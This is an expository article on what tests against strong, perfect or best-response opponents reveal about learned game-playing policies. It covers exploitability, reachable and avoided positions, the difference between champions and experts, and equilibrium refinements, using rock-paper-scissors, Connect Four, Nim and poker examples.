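# What tests against strong or optimal opponents can and cannot reveal about a learned policy

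## What does it mean to test a policy against a strong or optimal opponent?

A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. A chess program's policy picks a move in each position, and a robot controller's policy sets the motors according to sensor readings. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a software library for research on games, defines a policy as a function that gives, for every state, a probability for each available action. A policy may therefore always take the same action in a given state, or it may choose among several at random. A learned policy is usually stored in a neural network with far too many parameters for anyone to judge it by reading them, so people judge it by making it play. Often they run a number of games against the strongest opponent they can get and count the results. Those games show how the policy plays only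 in the positions that the two players reach, and what they reveal also depends a good deal on the kind of strong opponent used.

Most work on such tests concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one side wins whatever the other loses. Chess and Go are games of perfect information, where both players see everything. Poker is a game of imperfect information because players can't see their opponent's cards. Rock-paper-scissors is too, as Lanctot and colleagues show by rewriting it as a game of turns. One player writes a choice on a piece of paper and lays it face down, then the other does the same. The second player still doesn't know what the first one chose.

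Programs that play these games well usually look ahead before they move. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes two main ways to do this. Minimax search tries every move and every reply as deep as time allows, then picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, samples lines of play and deliberately leaves some moves out, and it worked much better in Go. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, combined this kind of search with a neural network and learned by playing against itself (self-play). *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) describes the training loop. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, the search uses both to find better moves, and the network then learns to imitate the search and to predict how the games ended. The best-known test of a learned policy against a strong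 opponent is probably the March 2016 match in Seoul in which AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1.

### Four kinds of strong opponent

Lee Sedol was strong in the everyday sense that he had beaten many other good players. Elo ratings measure this kind of strength. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about 0.91 points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016, *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*). But a rating summarises results against the opponents a player happened to meet, and it doesn't guarantee good play in any particular position. Neither does the strength of a chess engine. Engines are far better than any human, but Anderson and colleagues decline to use one to judge human mistakes, because an engine may rank one move above another when both lead to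 the same result.

They use tablebases instead. A tablebase lists the result under best play for every chess position with up to a set number of pieces (six in their study), computed by working backwards from final positions. A program that looks up its moves there is a perfect player for those positions, because it always makes a move that is best if both sides then play without error. In games with hidden information, the counterpart is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) offers researchers a near-perfect opponent of this sort for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. That opponent beat the winner of the last annual computer poker competition by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), while a strong professional wins around 5.

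A perfect player plays the same way against every opponent, whereas a best response is whichever opponent scores highest against one fixed policy, and it may do badly against all others.

In rock-paper-scissors, playing perfectly does nothing to exploit a weak opponent. The perfect player picks each option with probability one third, because an opponent could exploit any other mix. Against a player who always picks rock, it wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties the rest, so over time it only breaks even, although always picking paper would win every round. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain why near-perfect poker programs often win so little from bad players. A tester who saw only the even score against the perfect player would have no reason to suspect that the always-rock policy was weak.

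Nobody can compute an exact best response in a game the size of Go, so testers train an approximate one. They hold the tested policy fixed so that only the opponent learns, which makes ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) sufficient. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to simulated humanoid robots, including a game in which a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker beat the tested runner in 47% of attempts. The trained adversary won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay crumpled on the floor, and the resulting observations disrupted the runner's policy. The adversary was a poor blocker by ordinary standards, and when the runner was given a fixed, typical position in place of the adversary's real one, the runner won 99% of the time.

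Its 86% win rate is also only a lower bound, because a better-trained adversary might have won more often. The same caution applies to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reports a trained adversary's success rate as the estimated exploitability of the policy under test.

An opponent's name can be misleading. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) tests language models in five small games against four opponents: a rule that always bets, a frozen self-play program, a near-equilibrium player and a "Bayesian best-responder". They were chosen because each punishes different defects. The best-responder forms its beliefs by assuming that the language model plays the equilibrium, so it is not a best response to the policy being tested. In two of the five games, it falls back on a fixed policy.

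### Game value and exploitability

Write $u(\pi,\sigma)$ for the average score of a tested policy $\pi$ against an opponent $\sigma$. The game value is the average that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does:

$$v=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\,u(\pi,\sigma)$$

In a two-player zero-sum game the opponent can also hold the player down to exactly this figure, so $v$ is what happens when two perfect players meet. A best response $b(\pi)$ is an opponent that makes $u(\pi,\sigma)$ as small as it can go. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define exploitability as the distance between the two:

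$$\varepsilon(\pi)=v-u(\pi,b(\pi))$$

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so that $v=0$, and the tested policy picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always picks paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of $0.5-0.25=0.25$. Always picking rock would average 0 and always picking scissors −0.25, so paper is the best response and the policy's exploitability is 0.25.

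| Tested policy | Score against the perfect player | Score against a best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half rock, a quarter each of the others | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In many games the two seats differ, and a program needs a policy for each. Researchers then use NashConv, which adds up how much each seat could gain by switching to its best response while the other seat stays put:

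$$\text{NashConv}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\sum_{i=1}^{2}\big[u_i(b_i,\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi_1,\pi_2)\big]$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of seat $i$, $\pi_{-i}$ is the other seat's policy and $b_i$ is the best response to it. The pair's exploitability is half of NashConv. If two of the half-rock players meet, each could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.5 and exploitability is again 0.25. In a zero-sum game the two terms $u_i(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ cancel, so NashConv is the sum of the two best-response scores and can be computed without knowing the game value.

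The definitions imply that no opponent can push the tested policy's average score below $v-\varepsilon(\pi)$, and that a perfect opponent never lets it exceed $v$. Against a perfect opponent, the average score must therefore lie between $v-\varepsilon(\pi)$ and $v$, but the definitions don't determine where. All three policies in the table average $v$, the top of this range.

### What counts as a failure

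Evaluators use the word "failure" for at least three things, and a test that is good at catching one may be useless for another.

The simplest evidence from such a test is a lost game, but it is also the least informative. A loss does not show which decision caused it, and a win does not show that the decisions were sound. Kingston and colleagues remark that in card games, a player can make a poor decision and still win the hand.

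Anderson and colleagues define an error as a move in a single position that worsens the player's result under best play, either from a win to a draw or loss, or from a draw to a loss. No move in a lost position is an error, because the result cannot get worse, and they leave such positions out of their data. If a policy moves into a lost position on move ten and then plays thirty bad moves while still lost, only move ten counts as an error.

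Counting errors requires an oracle, a solver or database that gives the correct move or value for any position. Kong and colleagues had one for Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting chunks out of a grid and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. AlphaZero-type programs played 60 games against themselves on each of two rectangular boards, and the first move was an error in all 120 games. Because Chomp has no draws, every game still had a winner, so the experimenters could not have detected the errors from the results alone. Kong and colleagues therefore distinguish superhuman play, which means getting better results than people or strong programs, from perfect play, which means making an optimal move in every legal position.

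In games with hidden information, a habit may be a weakness even when each move is harmless on its own. Provost and colleagues distinguish moves that lose value against a perfect opponent from moves that a perfect player would also make, but at a different rate. Always picking rock in rock-paper-scissors is only the second kind of error, because every choice averages zero against the equilibrium player. Their poker opponent does not adapt to the player it faces, so they say the benchmark detects only the value-losing moves. The best language model they tested lost 16 big blinds per hundred hands to this opponent. They think the models are probably much more exploitable than these games show, because the models choose too predictably.

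A policy can also miss a gift, meaning an opponent's error that lets it do better than the game value. In chess, missing a gift is an error like any other, because the policy gives up a winning position, but it can happen only after the opponent has erred. In poker, a policy can miss most of a gift without making an error. When Timbers and colleagues matched a near-equilibrium policy against a weak learned one in Leduc poker, a very small poker game, the near-equilibrium policy won about 30% of what it could have. Whether that is a failure depends on what the policy is for. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), on a poker program that learns to exploit weak play, counts it as a failure and reports winnings as a share of what a best response would have earned. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) studies a compromise in which the policy profits from the opponent's mistakes while still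 guaranteeing at least the game value.

Anderson and colleagues mention a milder variant, in which a player has two moves that both keep the draw and picks the one that makes the game easier for the opponent. They do not count this as an error, and a perfect player would never punish it.

### Why testers want a strong opponent

Johanson and colleagues say a policy can be evaluated either by entering it in a tournament against other policies or by computing or bounding its worst-case performance. Tournaments are by far the more common method, but their results are relative. A win over another program shows that the winner is better than that program, at least in that pairing.

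It may even be impossible to rank the players consistently, because they can beat one another in a cycle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Go with two versions of AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. The version with a value network beat the version with a policy network 70% of the time, the policy-network version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value-network version 60% of the time. A single rating per player cannot represent this cycle, and Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents, so a player's Elo rises if the organisers add copies of an opponent it already beats.

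*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that a fixed set of weak opponents can reward brittle programs, which have learned to exploit those particular opponents but would do very badly against one that exploited them in return. Head-to-head results between good programs can miss this weakness too. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), programs for the card game *Legends of Code and Magic* that were closely matched against each other came out 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. That figure comes from one training run per program, so its exact size deserves little weight.

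*PokerSkill* (2026) tests language models only against the GTO Wizard program and argues that a weaker opponent would reveal less about the upper limit of their play. The choice is also practical, because that benchmark corrects for luck in the cards, and without the correction the same precision would take about thirty times as many hands. The argument for testing against a best response, the opponent that takes the most from a given policy, is stronger because it is a matter of logic. If a best response can take no more than a quarter of a point per round, no other opponent can take more, including opponents that no one has thought of yet. The same conclusion does not follow from results against a champion, a perfect player or an adversary whose training stopped before it reached a best response.

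A policy with a good worst case may not get good results in general. Johanson and colleagues computed exploitability, a measure of worst-case performance, for more than three dozen poker policies and found that those with lower exploitability did not always do better in tournaments.

Exploitability has a more basic defect in chess and Go. A program that always gives the same reply in the same position either has a losing line or does not, so its exploitability can hardly be anything but zero or the maximum. Evaluation practice reflects this difference between the two families of games. *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026), for instance, uses ratings for games of perfect information and exploitability for games with hidden information. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. The strong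 program is the better player, but a best response beats both every time, so their exploitability is the same. They suggest telling such programs apart by how much training an adversary needs before it starts to win. That measures how hard the losing line is to find, but not how many other losing lines there are.

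## Which situations can a test against a given opponent observe?

The positions that come up in a match depend on the tested policy's choices, the opponent's choices and chance (dice or the deal of the cards). The probability of reaching a position is the product of these three contributions, so if any of them is zero, the position never appears in the test.

### The probability of reaching a position

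Let $h$ be a line of play, the full sequence of moves and chance events that leads from the start of the game to some position. Its probability has one factor for each participant, as Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) set out in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*:

$$P(h)=P_c(h)\;P_\pi(h)\;P_\sigma(h)$$

$P_\pi(h)$ is the product of the probabilities that the tested policy gives to each of its own moves along the line. $P_\sigma(h)$ is the same product for the opponent's moves, and $P_c(h)$ is the same product for the chance events. Chess and Go have no chance events, so $P_c(h)$ is always 1.

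Suppose a poker program makes the bets that lead to some situation with probability 0.1, its opponent makes the matching bets with probability 0.05, and the right cards come with probability 0.2. The situation then arises in one hand in a thousand, and a tester needs about 3,000 hands for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the opponent always makes the matching bets, the situation arises in one hand in fifty, and about 150 hands are enough. No opponent can make it more frequent than that, because the opponent controls neither the cards nor the program's betting probabilities.

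If any move in a line of play has probability zero, the line will never occur, no matter how many games are played. Such moves are common in board games because many programs always make the same move in the same position. When two of these programs play repeatedly from the normal starting position, with the same program moving first, every game is identical. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into a 42-cell grid and try to line up four, such a match visits at most 43 positions, including the empty grid.

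A test may still reach a position when one line leading to it contains a move with probability zero, because other lines can lead there too. *Solving games*, by Heule and Rothkrantz, shows a Connect Four position that three different move orders produce after four moves. The probability of reaching a position is the sum of the probabilities of all the lines that lead to it, so it is zero only if every one of those lines contains a move with probability zero.

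In a game with hidden information, such as poker, a program can't distinguish lines that differ only in the opponent's cards. Its own factor in the probability of each of these lines is the same, because it has seen the same things and made the same choices. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) uses this to save computation. There are 1,326 possible two-card hands, so 2,652 numbers, one per hand for each player, are enough to record what the players' choices contribute to the probability of every possible deal. Storing one number per deal would take more than a hundred times as many. A tester with access to the policy can also compute its factor for any line without an opponent, and so check whether the policy itself rules that line out.

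### Three classes of position

For a fixed policy and a fixed opponent, the factors divide the legal positions into three classes. A position is visited if all the factors are above zero on at least one line to it, and the test will observe it if it runs long enough. A position is reachable but unvisited if the policy and chance allow it but this opponent never makes the moves that lead there, although another opponent could. The remaining positions are avoided, meaning that the policy's factor is zero on every line to them, so no opponent can bring them about.

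Changing the opponent moves positions between the visited and the unvisited. It cannot do anything about avoided positions.

These classes can differ enormously in size. *Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) counts the Connect Four positions that can arise when one side plays perfectly and the other plays any legal move. When several moves are equally good, the perfect player always chooses the one nearest the centre, and the left one if two are equally near. The count starts from the empty grid. It adds the positions after every legal move on the free side's turn, but only the position after the chosen move on the perfect player's turn. The same procedure works for any policy that always makes the same move in the same position, including a bad one.

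After two discs, the rules of Connect Four allow 49 positions. If the perfect player moves first, it takes the middle column, and the opponent's seven possible replies give seven positions. If it moves second, it has one reply to each of the opponent's seven possible openings, which gives seven more. One position appears in both sets, so only 13 of the 49 can occur against this player. Over the whole game, Takizawa counts 342,134,570 positions that can occur against it, for both seats together, out of 4,531,985,219,092 legal ones, or about one in 13,000. A single opponent that always plays the same move in the same position reaches at most 43 of these from one seat.

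The exact share depends on the policy. Takizawa notes that a different tie-breaking rule could change the count noticeably, and a policy that chooses at random among several good moves would reach more of the game's positions.

### A game with four regions

A small invented game shows how the classes affect test results. The tested policy moves first and can go left or right. If it goes right, play enters region D. If it goes left, the opponent chooses region A, B or C. Each region is a stretch of play that the policy may handle well or badly. The payoffs below are the policy's.

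| Region | Payoff with correct play | Payoff the policy gets | Who decides whether play goes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Opponent |
| B | +1 | −1 | Opponent |
| C | +1 | −0.5 | Opponent |
| D | 0 | −1 | The policy, which never does |

If both sides play correctly, going left is worth 0 because the opponent will choose A. Going right is also worth 0, so the game value is 0. The tested policy always goes left.

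A perfect player assumes correct play in every region. Under that assumption, choosing either B or C would lose it a point, so it always chooses A. The policy plays A correctly and scores 0, which is the game value, so the tester sees no failure however many games they play.

A best response chooses based on what the policy actually gets, which is 0 in A, −1 in B and −0.5 in C. It therefore chooses B, and the policy's exploitability is $0-(-1)=1$. The policy also loses in C, but the best response never chooses C because the opponent gains more in B. A tester who studied these games would find the fault in B but see no evidence of the one in C.

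Suppose engineers now repair B, so that the policy gets +1 there. The worst region an opponent can choose is then C, and exploitability falls to 0.5. A new best response exposes the fault in C as well. Once the engineers repair C, the worst region an opponent can choose is A, and exploitability is 0. The policy would still play D badly, but no opponent can take it there.

Exploitability depends only on the worst reachable region, so it would still be 1 with a hundred regions like B. If the engineers had repaired C first, exploitability would have stayed at 1 and the repair would have looked worthless.

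Some reachable faults would never lower the policy's score against a best response. If the policy got +0.25 in C, where correct play gets +1, it would miss most of the profit available from the opponent's mistake. But an opponent trying to minimize the policy's score would always prefer A, where the policy gets 0. Repeated rounds of best responses and repairs can find every region where the policy falls below the game value, but they will not find the places where it merely fails to profit from a mistake.

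### Weakly and strongly solved games

Researchers who solve games by computer also have to decide which positions to cover. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) lists three levels. A game is ultra-weakly solved when the result of perfect play from the start is known, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. It is weakly solved when there is also a practical strategy by which each side can secure that result from the start. It is strongly solved when the result is known for every position that can arise.

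Othello is weakly solved, and perfect play ends in a draw. Takizawa's program never loses from the normal start. It looks up results in a table while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses an existing Othello program that can calculate the rest. Connect Four is strongly solved. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes an 89.6-gigabyte table that gives the result of every position as a win, draw or loss. The table took 47 hours to compute on one processor core.

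A weak solution may also be wrong in positions it does not avoid. Heule and Rothkrantz point out that if a game is a draw and the opponent makes a mistake, a player with a weak solution does not necessarily know how to win. The strategy only has to secure the draw. A player who got 0 in regions B and C of the invented game would meet this standard, although correct play there is worth +1.

Takizawa proposes a level between weak and strong, the semi-strong solution, which covers exactly the positions counted above for Connect Four. It must be correct in every position that can arise when at least one side has played perfectly, so it includes how to win after the other side's mistakes. It leaves out positions that can arise only if both sides err. Every strong solution is also semi-strong, and every semi-strong solution is also weak.

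The saving can be large. For Othello on a six-by-six board, the semi-strong solution stores about 97 million positions. When Takizawa tried to list all the game's legal positions, the computer ran out of storage after more than 4 trillion, before it had listed any position with more than 25 of the 36 squares filled.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, apply a similar distinction to players. A champion gets the right result, a win or a draw, against any opponent from the game's normal starting position, while an expert plays the best move in every legal position. They compare a champion to a fighter who is superb on the savanna and hopeless in the jungle, but can always force the fight onto the savanna. They also describe a board for Nim, a game of taking counters from heaps, on which a program could become a champion by memorising a few opening moves.

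After the repairs to B and C, the policy in the four-region game is a champion but not an expert, and D is its jungle. A champion that avoids nothing can also fail to be an expert, if it draws games that it could have won after the opponent's mistakes.

The two standards are hard to measure in practice. Zhou and Riis measure the champion standard with Elo ratings from games against earlier versions of the same program, but these ratings can't show that the program would play well against every opponent. For the expert standard, they check how often the move the policy network rates highest is a winning one, which the mathematics of Nim allows them to do exactly. This accuracy figure describes the network alone, before the search that chooses the actual move, so it may understate how well the complete program plays. Kong and colleagues cite the distinction between the two standards as a reason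 to check AlphaZero-type programs against an oracle.

Zhou and Riis also suggest that in some games a player can't become a champion without becoming an expert. They think this is most likely in games where the winning side can't restrict the opponent enough to keep play in familiar positions. They call the idea intuitively plausible but don't prove it.

In some contrived games, a policy must be an expert to win against every opponent. In one such game, the opponent picks one of a hundred puzzles and the policy gives a single answer, which wins if it is right and loses if it is wrong. To win against every opponent, the policy must know all hundred answers. This is because the opponent can bring about every position, and every error gives the policy a worse result than it could have had.

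Ordinary board games seldom meet both conditions. If a policy has two good moves that lead to separate parts of the game, it can always choose the same one and play arbitrarily badly after the other. Connect Four is clearly not the kind of game Zhou and Riis have in mind. A program could play perfectly in Takizawa's 342 million positions, play randomly in the other 4.5 trillion, and still play at a champion's level whether it moved first or second.

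Their suggestion is more plausible as a claim about learning. A network too small to memorise hundreds of millions of positions has to find patterns that cover many of them, and those patterns may also hold in positions the policy never reaches. However, in Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Riis describes AlphaZero-style programs that become competitive at Nim but miss the best move in many positions, even though the game has a complete mathematical solution. This doesn't refute the suggestion, because a competitive program is not necessarily a champion.

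### When unreached errors matter

An error in a position the policy avoids does not affect results as long as the policy does not change and always begins from the same start. A program built to win tournaments from the usual opening position may therefore never need to be an expert. Errors in positions that are reachable but unvisited are more worrying, because a change of opponent is enough to expose them. For example, the policy in the four-region game could draw a thousand games against perfect players and then lose every game to a beginner who habitually enters B.

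A change of starting position can expose avoided positions too. The probability of reaching a position then depends only on moves made after the new start, so the earlier choices that kept the policy out of trouble no longer count. If the invented game starts inside D, the policy loses at once. Composed chess problems are a real example. Zhou and Riis find it unsurprising that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, can struggle with them, since its training rewards winning from the normal start. The same can happen whenever a policy takes over partway through a task that a person or another program began. Testers can look for such weaknesses by starting tests from other positions.

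Retraining changes the policy's own factor. Suppose engineers repair B and C, then retrain the policy for an unrelated reason, and it now moves right one time in ten. Its average score against a perfect player falls to $0.9\times 0+0.1\times(-1)=-0.1$, and its exploitability rises from 0 to 0.1. Someone comparing the two versions might conclude that retraining damaged the policy's play in D, when it only made an old fault reachable. Such faults may persist for a long time because self-play from the normal start gives little training in positions that rarely come up.

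Unreached errors also cause trouble when a program works out part of its policy in one game and uses it in another. Strong poker programs, for example, begin with a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and recompute the part they need as each hand unfolds. The opponent's earlier strategy is unknown, so to be safe, the program solves an auxiliary game in which the opponent may either enter the current stage of the hand or stop and collect what a best response would have won there against the blueprint.

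Kubíček and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a version of matching pennies. One player secretly picks heads or tails. The program then picks heads, tails or forfeit, scoring 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −1 for forfeiting. Forfeiting is always the worst choice, but suppose the blueprint forfeits half the time and picks heads the other half. It averages 0 against heads and −0.5 against tails, whereas picking heads or tails with equal probability would average 0.5 against either.

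In the auxiliary game, the opponent can collect those same amounts by stopping. It gains nothing more by entering, so it may as well stop every time, and then how the program would play after an entry doesn't affect the score. The blueprint is therefore an equilibrium strategy in the auxiliary game, even though it forfeits. But the real game has no option to stop, so a program that used this solution would keep forfeiting half its rounds.

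Kubíček and colleagues propose fixing this by making the opponent in the auxiliary game choose every option, including entry, with at least a small probability. Forfeits then lower the program's expected payoff, so the solver tends to remove them. In experiments on several standard benchmark games, this could cut the exploitability of the program's overall strategy by more than half.

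## Why does a perfect player stay away from a policy's weak regions?

In the four-region game, the perfect player stayed out of regions B and C because it judged them by the result they would lead to if both sides played correctly. It chooses its moves on the same assumption in any game.

$V(s)$ is the result that the tested policy could guarantee itself from position $s$ with best play, and $W(s)$ is the worst result an opponent can inflict on it from $s$, given the moves it actually makes. $W(s)$ is never higher than $V(s)$, and in a weak region it is much lower. In a game of perfect information, a perfect player moves to the position with the lowest $V$, while an opponent playing a best response to the policy moves to the one with the lowest $W$. The perfect player never calculates the gap $V(s)-W(s)$, which measures the size of the weakness.

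### Sacrifices, ties and repeated lines

Suppose a chess position is a draw, and the policy's opponent can offer a piece as bait. The right reply wins for the policy, but the policy always gives the wrong one and loses. A best response to this policy always offers the piece, but a perfect player never does, because the offer loses against the right reply.

Chess has only three results, so a perfect player may give away a pawn or even a queen if the result under best play stays the same. It has no preference among the moves that keep that result. One drawing move may leave the policy with no way to go wrong, and another may force it to find ten difficult moves in a row, but $V$ is the same after both.

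AlphaZero is not a perfect player, but it also assumes its opponent is as strong as itself. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a position in which AlphaZero, playing Black, pushes a pawn and forces a draw. A grandmaster who saw the analysis called this the worst of the many drawing moves in practical terms. Black could have played on without risk, and White might have made a mistake. If the game had been meant to test White, it would have ended just before the difficult part.

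In a lost position every move loses, so all moves are equally good. Jansen (1990), in *Problematic Positions and Speculative Play*, points out that the exclamation mark, which chess writers put after a very good move, therefore has no meaning in game theory. A perfect player that is losing has no reason to set a trap and may lose in the simplest way available. Some programs that play from tablebases also follow a rule to lose as slowly as possible. But the distance to the end also assumes best replies, so the longest defence isn't necessarily the hardest to beat.

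The way a perfect player breaks ties greatly affects how many positions a test covers. If it always breaks them in the same way, it may repeat a single game. Random tie-breaking reaches more positions and, in a lost position, allows any legal move. Connect Four, for example, is a win for whoever moves first. When the policy moves first, a perfect opponent that breaks ties at random therefore picks randomly from all legal moves until the policy gives up the win, so the test can reach many different positions. When the perfect player is not losing, however, it chooses only among the moves that keep the result, and there may be only one.

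### A Nim board with one correct opening

In Nim, a move takes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter on the board wins. Zhou and Riis separate champions from experts using a board with one heap of two counters and many heaps of one. Suppose there are 100 heaps of one, which we will call singles.

Once the large heap is gone or down to one counter, every move must remove exactly one counter, so the player to move wins if the number left is odd. The outcome therefore depends on who first takes from the large heap and how many counters they take. A player who finds it intact should leave an even number of singles. If the number of singles is already even, the player should take both counters from the large heap. If it is odd, the player should take only one, which turns the large heap into another single.

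A policy that takes both counters from the large heap whenever it can will win if it moves first, because it leaves 100 singles and takes the last of them whatever the opponent does. If it moves second, a perfect player takes both counters on the first move. The policy then faces 100 singles, where every move is equivalent, and loses as any player would. It gets the game value whether it moves first or second, so its exploitability is 0.

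An opponent who moves first has 102 possible opening moves, of which only one is correct.

| Opponent's opening | Number of such moves | What the policy faces | Policy's result | Result with correct play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both counters from the large heap | 1 | 100 singles | Loss | Loss |
| One counter from the large heap | 1 | 101 singles | Win | Win |
| A single | 100 | The large heap and 99 singles | Loss | Win |

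In the last row, the policy takes both counters as usual and leaves 99 singles. It loses because 99 is odd and the opponent moves next. Taking one counter would have left 100 singles and won. An opponent who opens at random therefore beats this policy in 101 games out of 102, but would win one game in 102 against correct play.

A perfect player wins every game from this seat against either policy, so its results can't distinguish them. A best response also wins every game. It may open with a single, which is an error but still beats this policy. Since the score would be the same, only someone who checked the moves against the theory of Nim would notice.

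While the large heap is intact, there can be anywhere from 0 to 100 singles, and the policy chooses wrongly in the 50 cases where the number is odd. Only one of these positions, the one with 99 singles, is reachable. No opponent can exploit the errors in the other 49, because the policy would already have emptied the large heap on an earlier turn.

A learned policy could easily pick up such a habit. To play well in positions other than the opening, it would have to work out whether the number of singles is odd or even, which Zhou and Riis say is hard for neural networks to learn. A partial view of a chess or Go board usually gives some indication of who is ahead, but a Nim position with one heap hidden may give none. Because the memorised opening already wins, self-play on this board does little to teach the policy the odd-even rule.

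### What zero exploitability leaves open

The Nim policy is one case of a general rule. Take a game without chance or hidden information, and a policy that always makes the same move in the same position. If its exploitability is 0, then $W(s)\geq v$ in every position $s$ that some opponent can bring about, since otherwise that opponent could steer the game to $s$ and hold the policy below the game value. The amount that the policy can lose through its own errors from $s$ onwards therefore has a limit:

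$$V(s)-W(s)\;\leq\;V(s)-v$$

The right-hand side is the gift, the amount by which the opponent's errors have raised the policy's prospects above the game value. If the opponent has made no errors, the gift is zero, and the amount the policy can lose is also zero. So in reachable positions, a policy with zero exploitability can err only by giving back some or all of a gift. On the Nim board, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the value of moving second is −1. If the opponent takes a single, the policy's prospects rise to +1, and the policy then gives back both points. The rule doesn't limit how badly a policy plays in positions it avoids.

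In games with dice or hidden cards, a policy with zero exploitability still averages at least the game value against every opponent. Its faults can only reduce what it wins from opponents who make mistakes, although in these games it is harder to identify which decision failed to exploit a mistake.

A policy's failure to exploit its opponents' mistakes doesn't matter if its users need only a guarantee, such as a draw in a drawn game, or if all its future opponents will be close to perfect and so rarely make mistakes. But most games between people are not like this. Jansen (1992) argues in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* that in any real game at least one player is trying to do better than the game value, which is possible only if the other makes a mistake. In a drawn game, this means a player can win only if the opponent makes a mistake. A policy with zero exploitability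 could fail to exploit such mistakes and draw with every beginner it meets. Choosing between two policies with zero exploitability for use against ordinary players therefore requires some other comparison.

### Near-perfect poker against a weak program

A near-equilibrium poker player does win something from a weak opponent, because some bad moves lose money against anyone. How much of the weakness this exposes can vary greatly between games. Timbers and colleagues found that near-equilibrium players won only about 30% of the available reward in Leduc poker, but 87% in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game in which players bid on hidden dice.

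The weak opponent came from 100,000 games of training with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method. It was slightly more exploitable than a policy that picks legal moves at random. The near-equilibrium policy came from 1,000 rounds of CFR+, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a policy towards actions that would have done better. Its exploitability in Leduc poker, which uses six cards and two betting rounds, was about 0.00001.

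The CFR+ policy won an average of 0.72 per game of Leduc from each seat, or 1.44 for the two seats together, while exact best responses would have won 4.78. An adversary trained against the A2C policy came much closer to the maximum in both games, winning 93% of it in Leduc and 97% in Liar's Dice.

Timbers and colleagues attribute the shortfall to near-equilibrium play in general, not to CFR+ in particular, but they don't explain why it was so much larger in Leduc. Perhaps more of the A2C policy's faults there were ones that only an opponent that adapted to them could exploit. The Leduc result alone would have made the policy look moderately weak, but it was about as exploitable as random play. Because the share differed so much between the two games, a tester can't apply a standard correction to results against a near-perfect player.

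### Making every position slightly likely

Game theorists found the same blind spot when defining a good policy. A Nash equilibrium places almost no demands on play in positions that neither side's policy leads to. An equilibrium policy may therefore respond badly when a real opponent's mistake brings play into such a position, as Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*.

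The usual remedy comes from the economist Reinhard Selten. Suppose that a player's hand sometimes trembles, so that every available action $a$ in every situation $s$ has at least a small probability $\varepsilon$:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\geq\varepsilon$$

Every position that the rules and chance allow now has some probability of being reached, so a bad reply anywhere lowers the player's expected score. One finds an equilibrium of this altered game for smaller and smaller values of $\varepsilon$. The policies that these solutions approach are called an extensive-form perfect equilibrium. Such stricter conditions are called equilibrium refinements. Another is quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which each player allows for the opponent's future trembles but not for its own.

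On the Nim board, an opponent who makes each of the 102 opening moves with probability at least $\varepsilon$ will take a single with probability at least $100\varepsilon$. The policy's wrong reply then lowers its score by two points, so this error lowers its expected score by at least $200\varepsilon$ per game. That loss is positive for every $\varepsilon > 0$, so the policy is no longer part of an equilibrium. The policy also makes accidental moves, so it sometimes leaves the large heap alone and reaches the positions it used to avoid.

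Some of those positions remain extremely unlikely. To reach the one with the large heap and a single heap of one, the players must make 99 wrong moves in a row. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and nobody trembles more than required, the probability is about $10^{-139}$. In theory even this probability forces the right reply, but a solver that works with rounded numbers may never register its effect. Kubíček and colleagues say that the conditions these refinements impose often make the computation numerically unstable. According to Ren and colleagues, methods that keep $\varepsilon$ fixed must also trade accuracy against speed, so their algorithm adjusts $\varepsilon$ as it runs.

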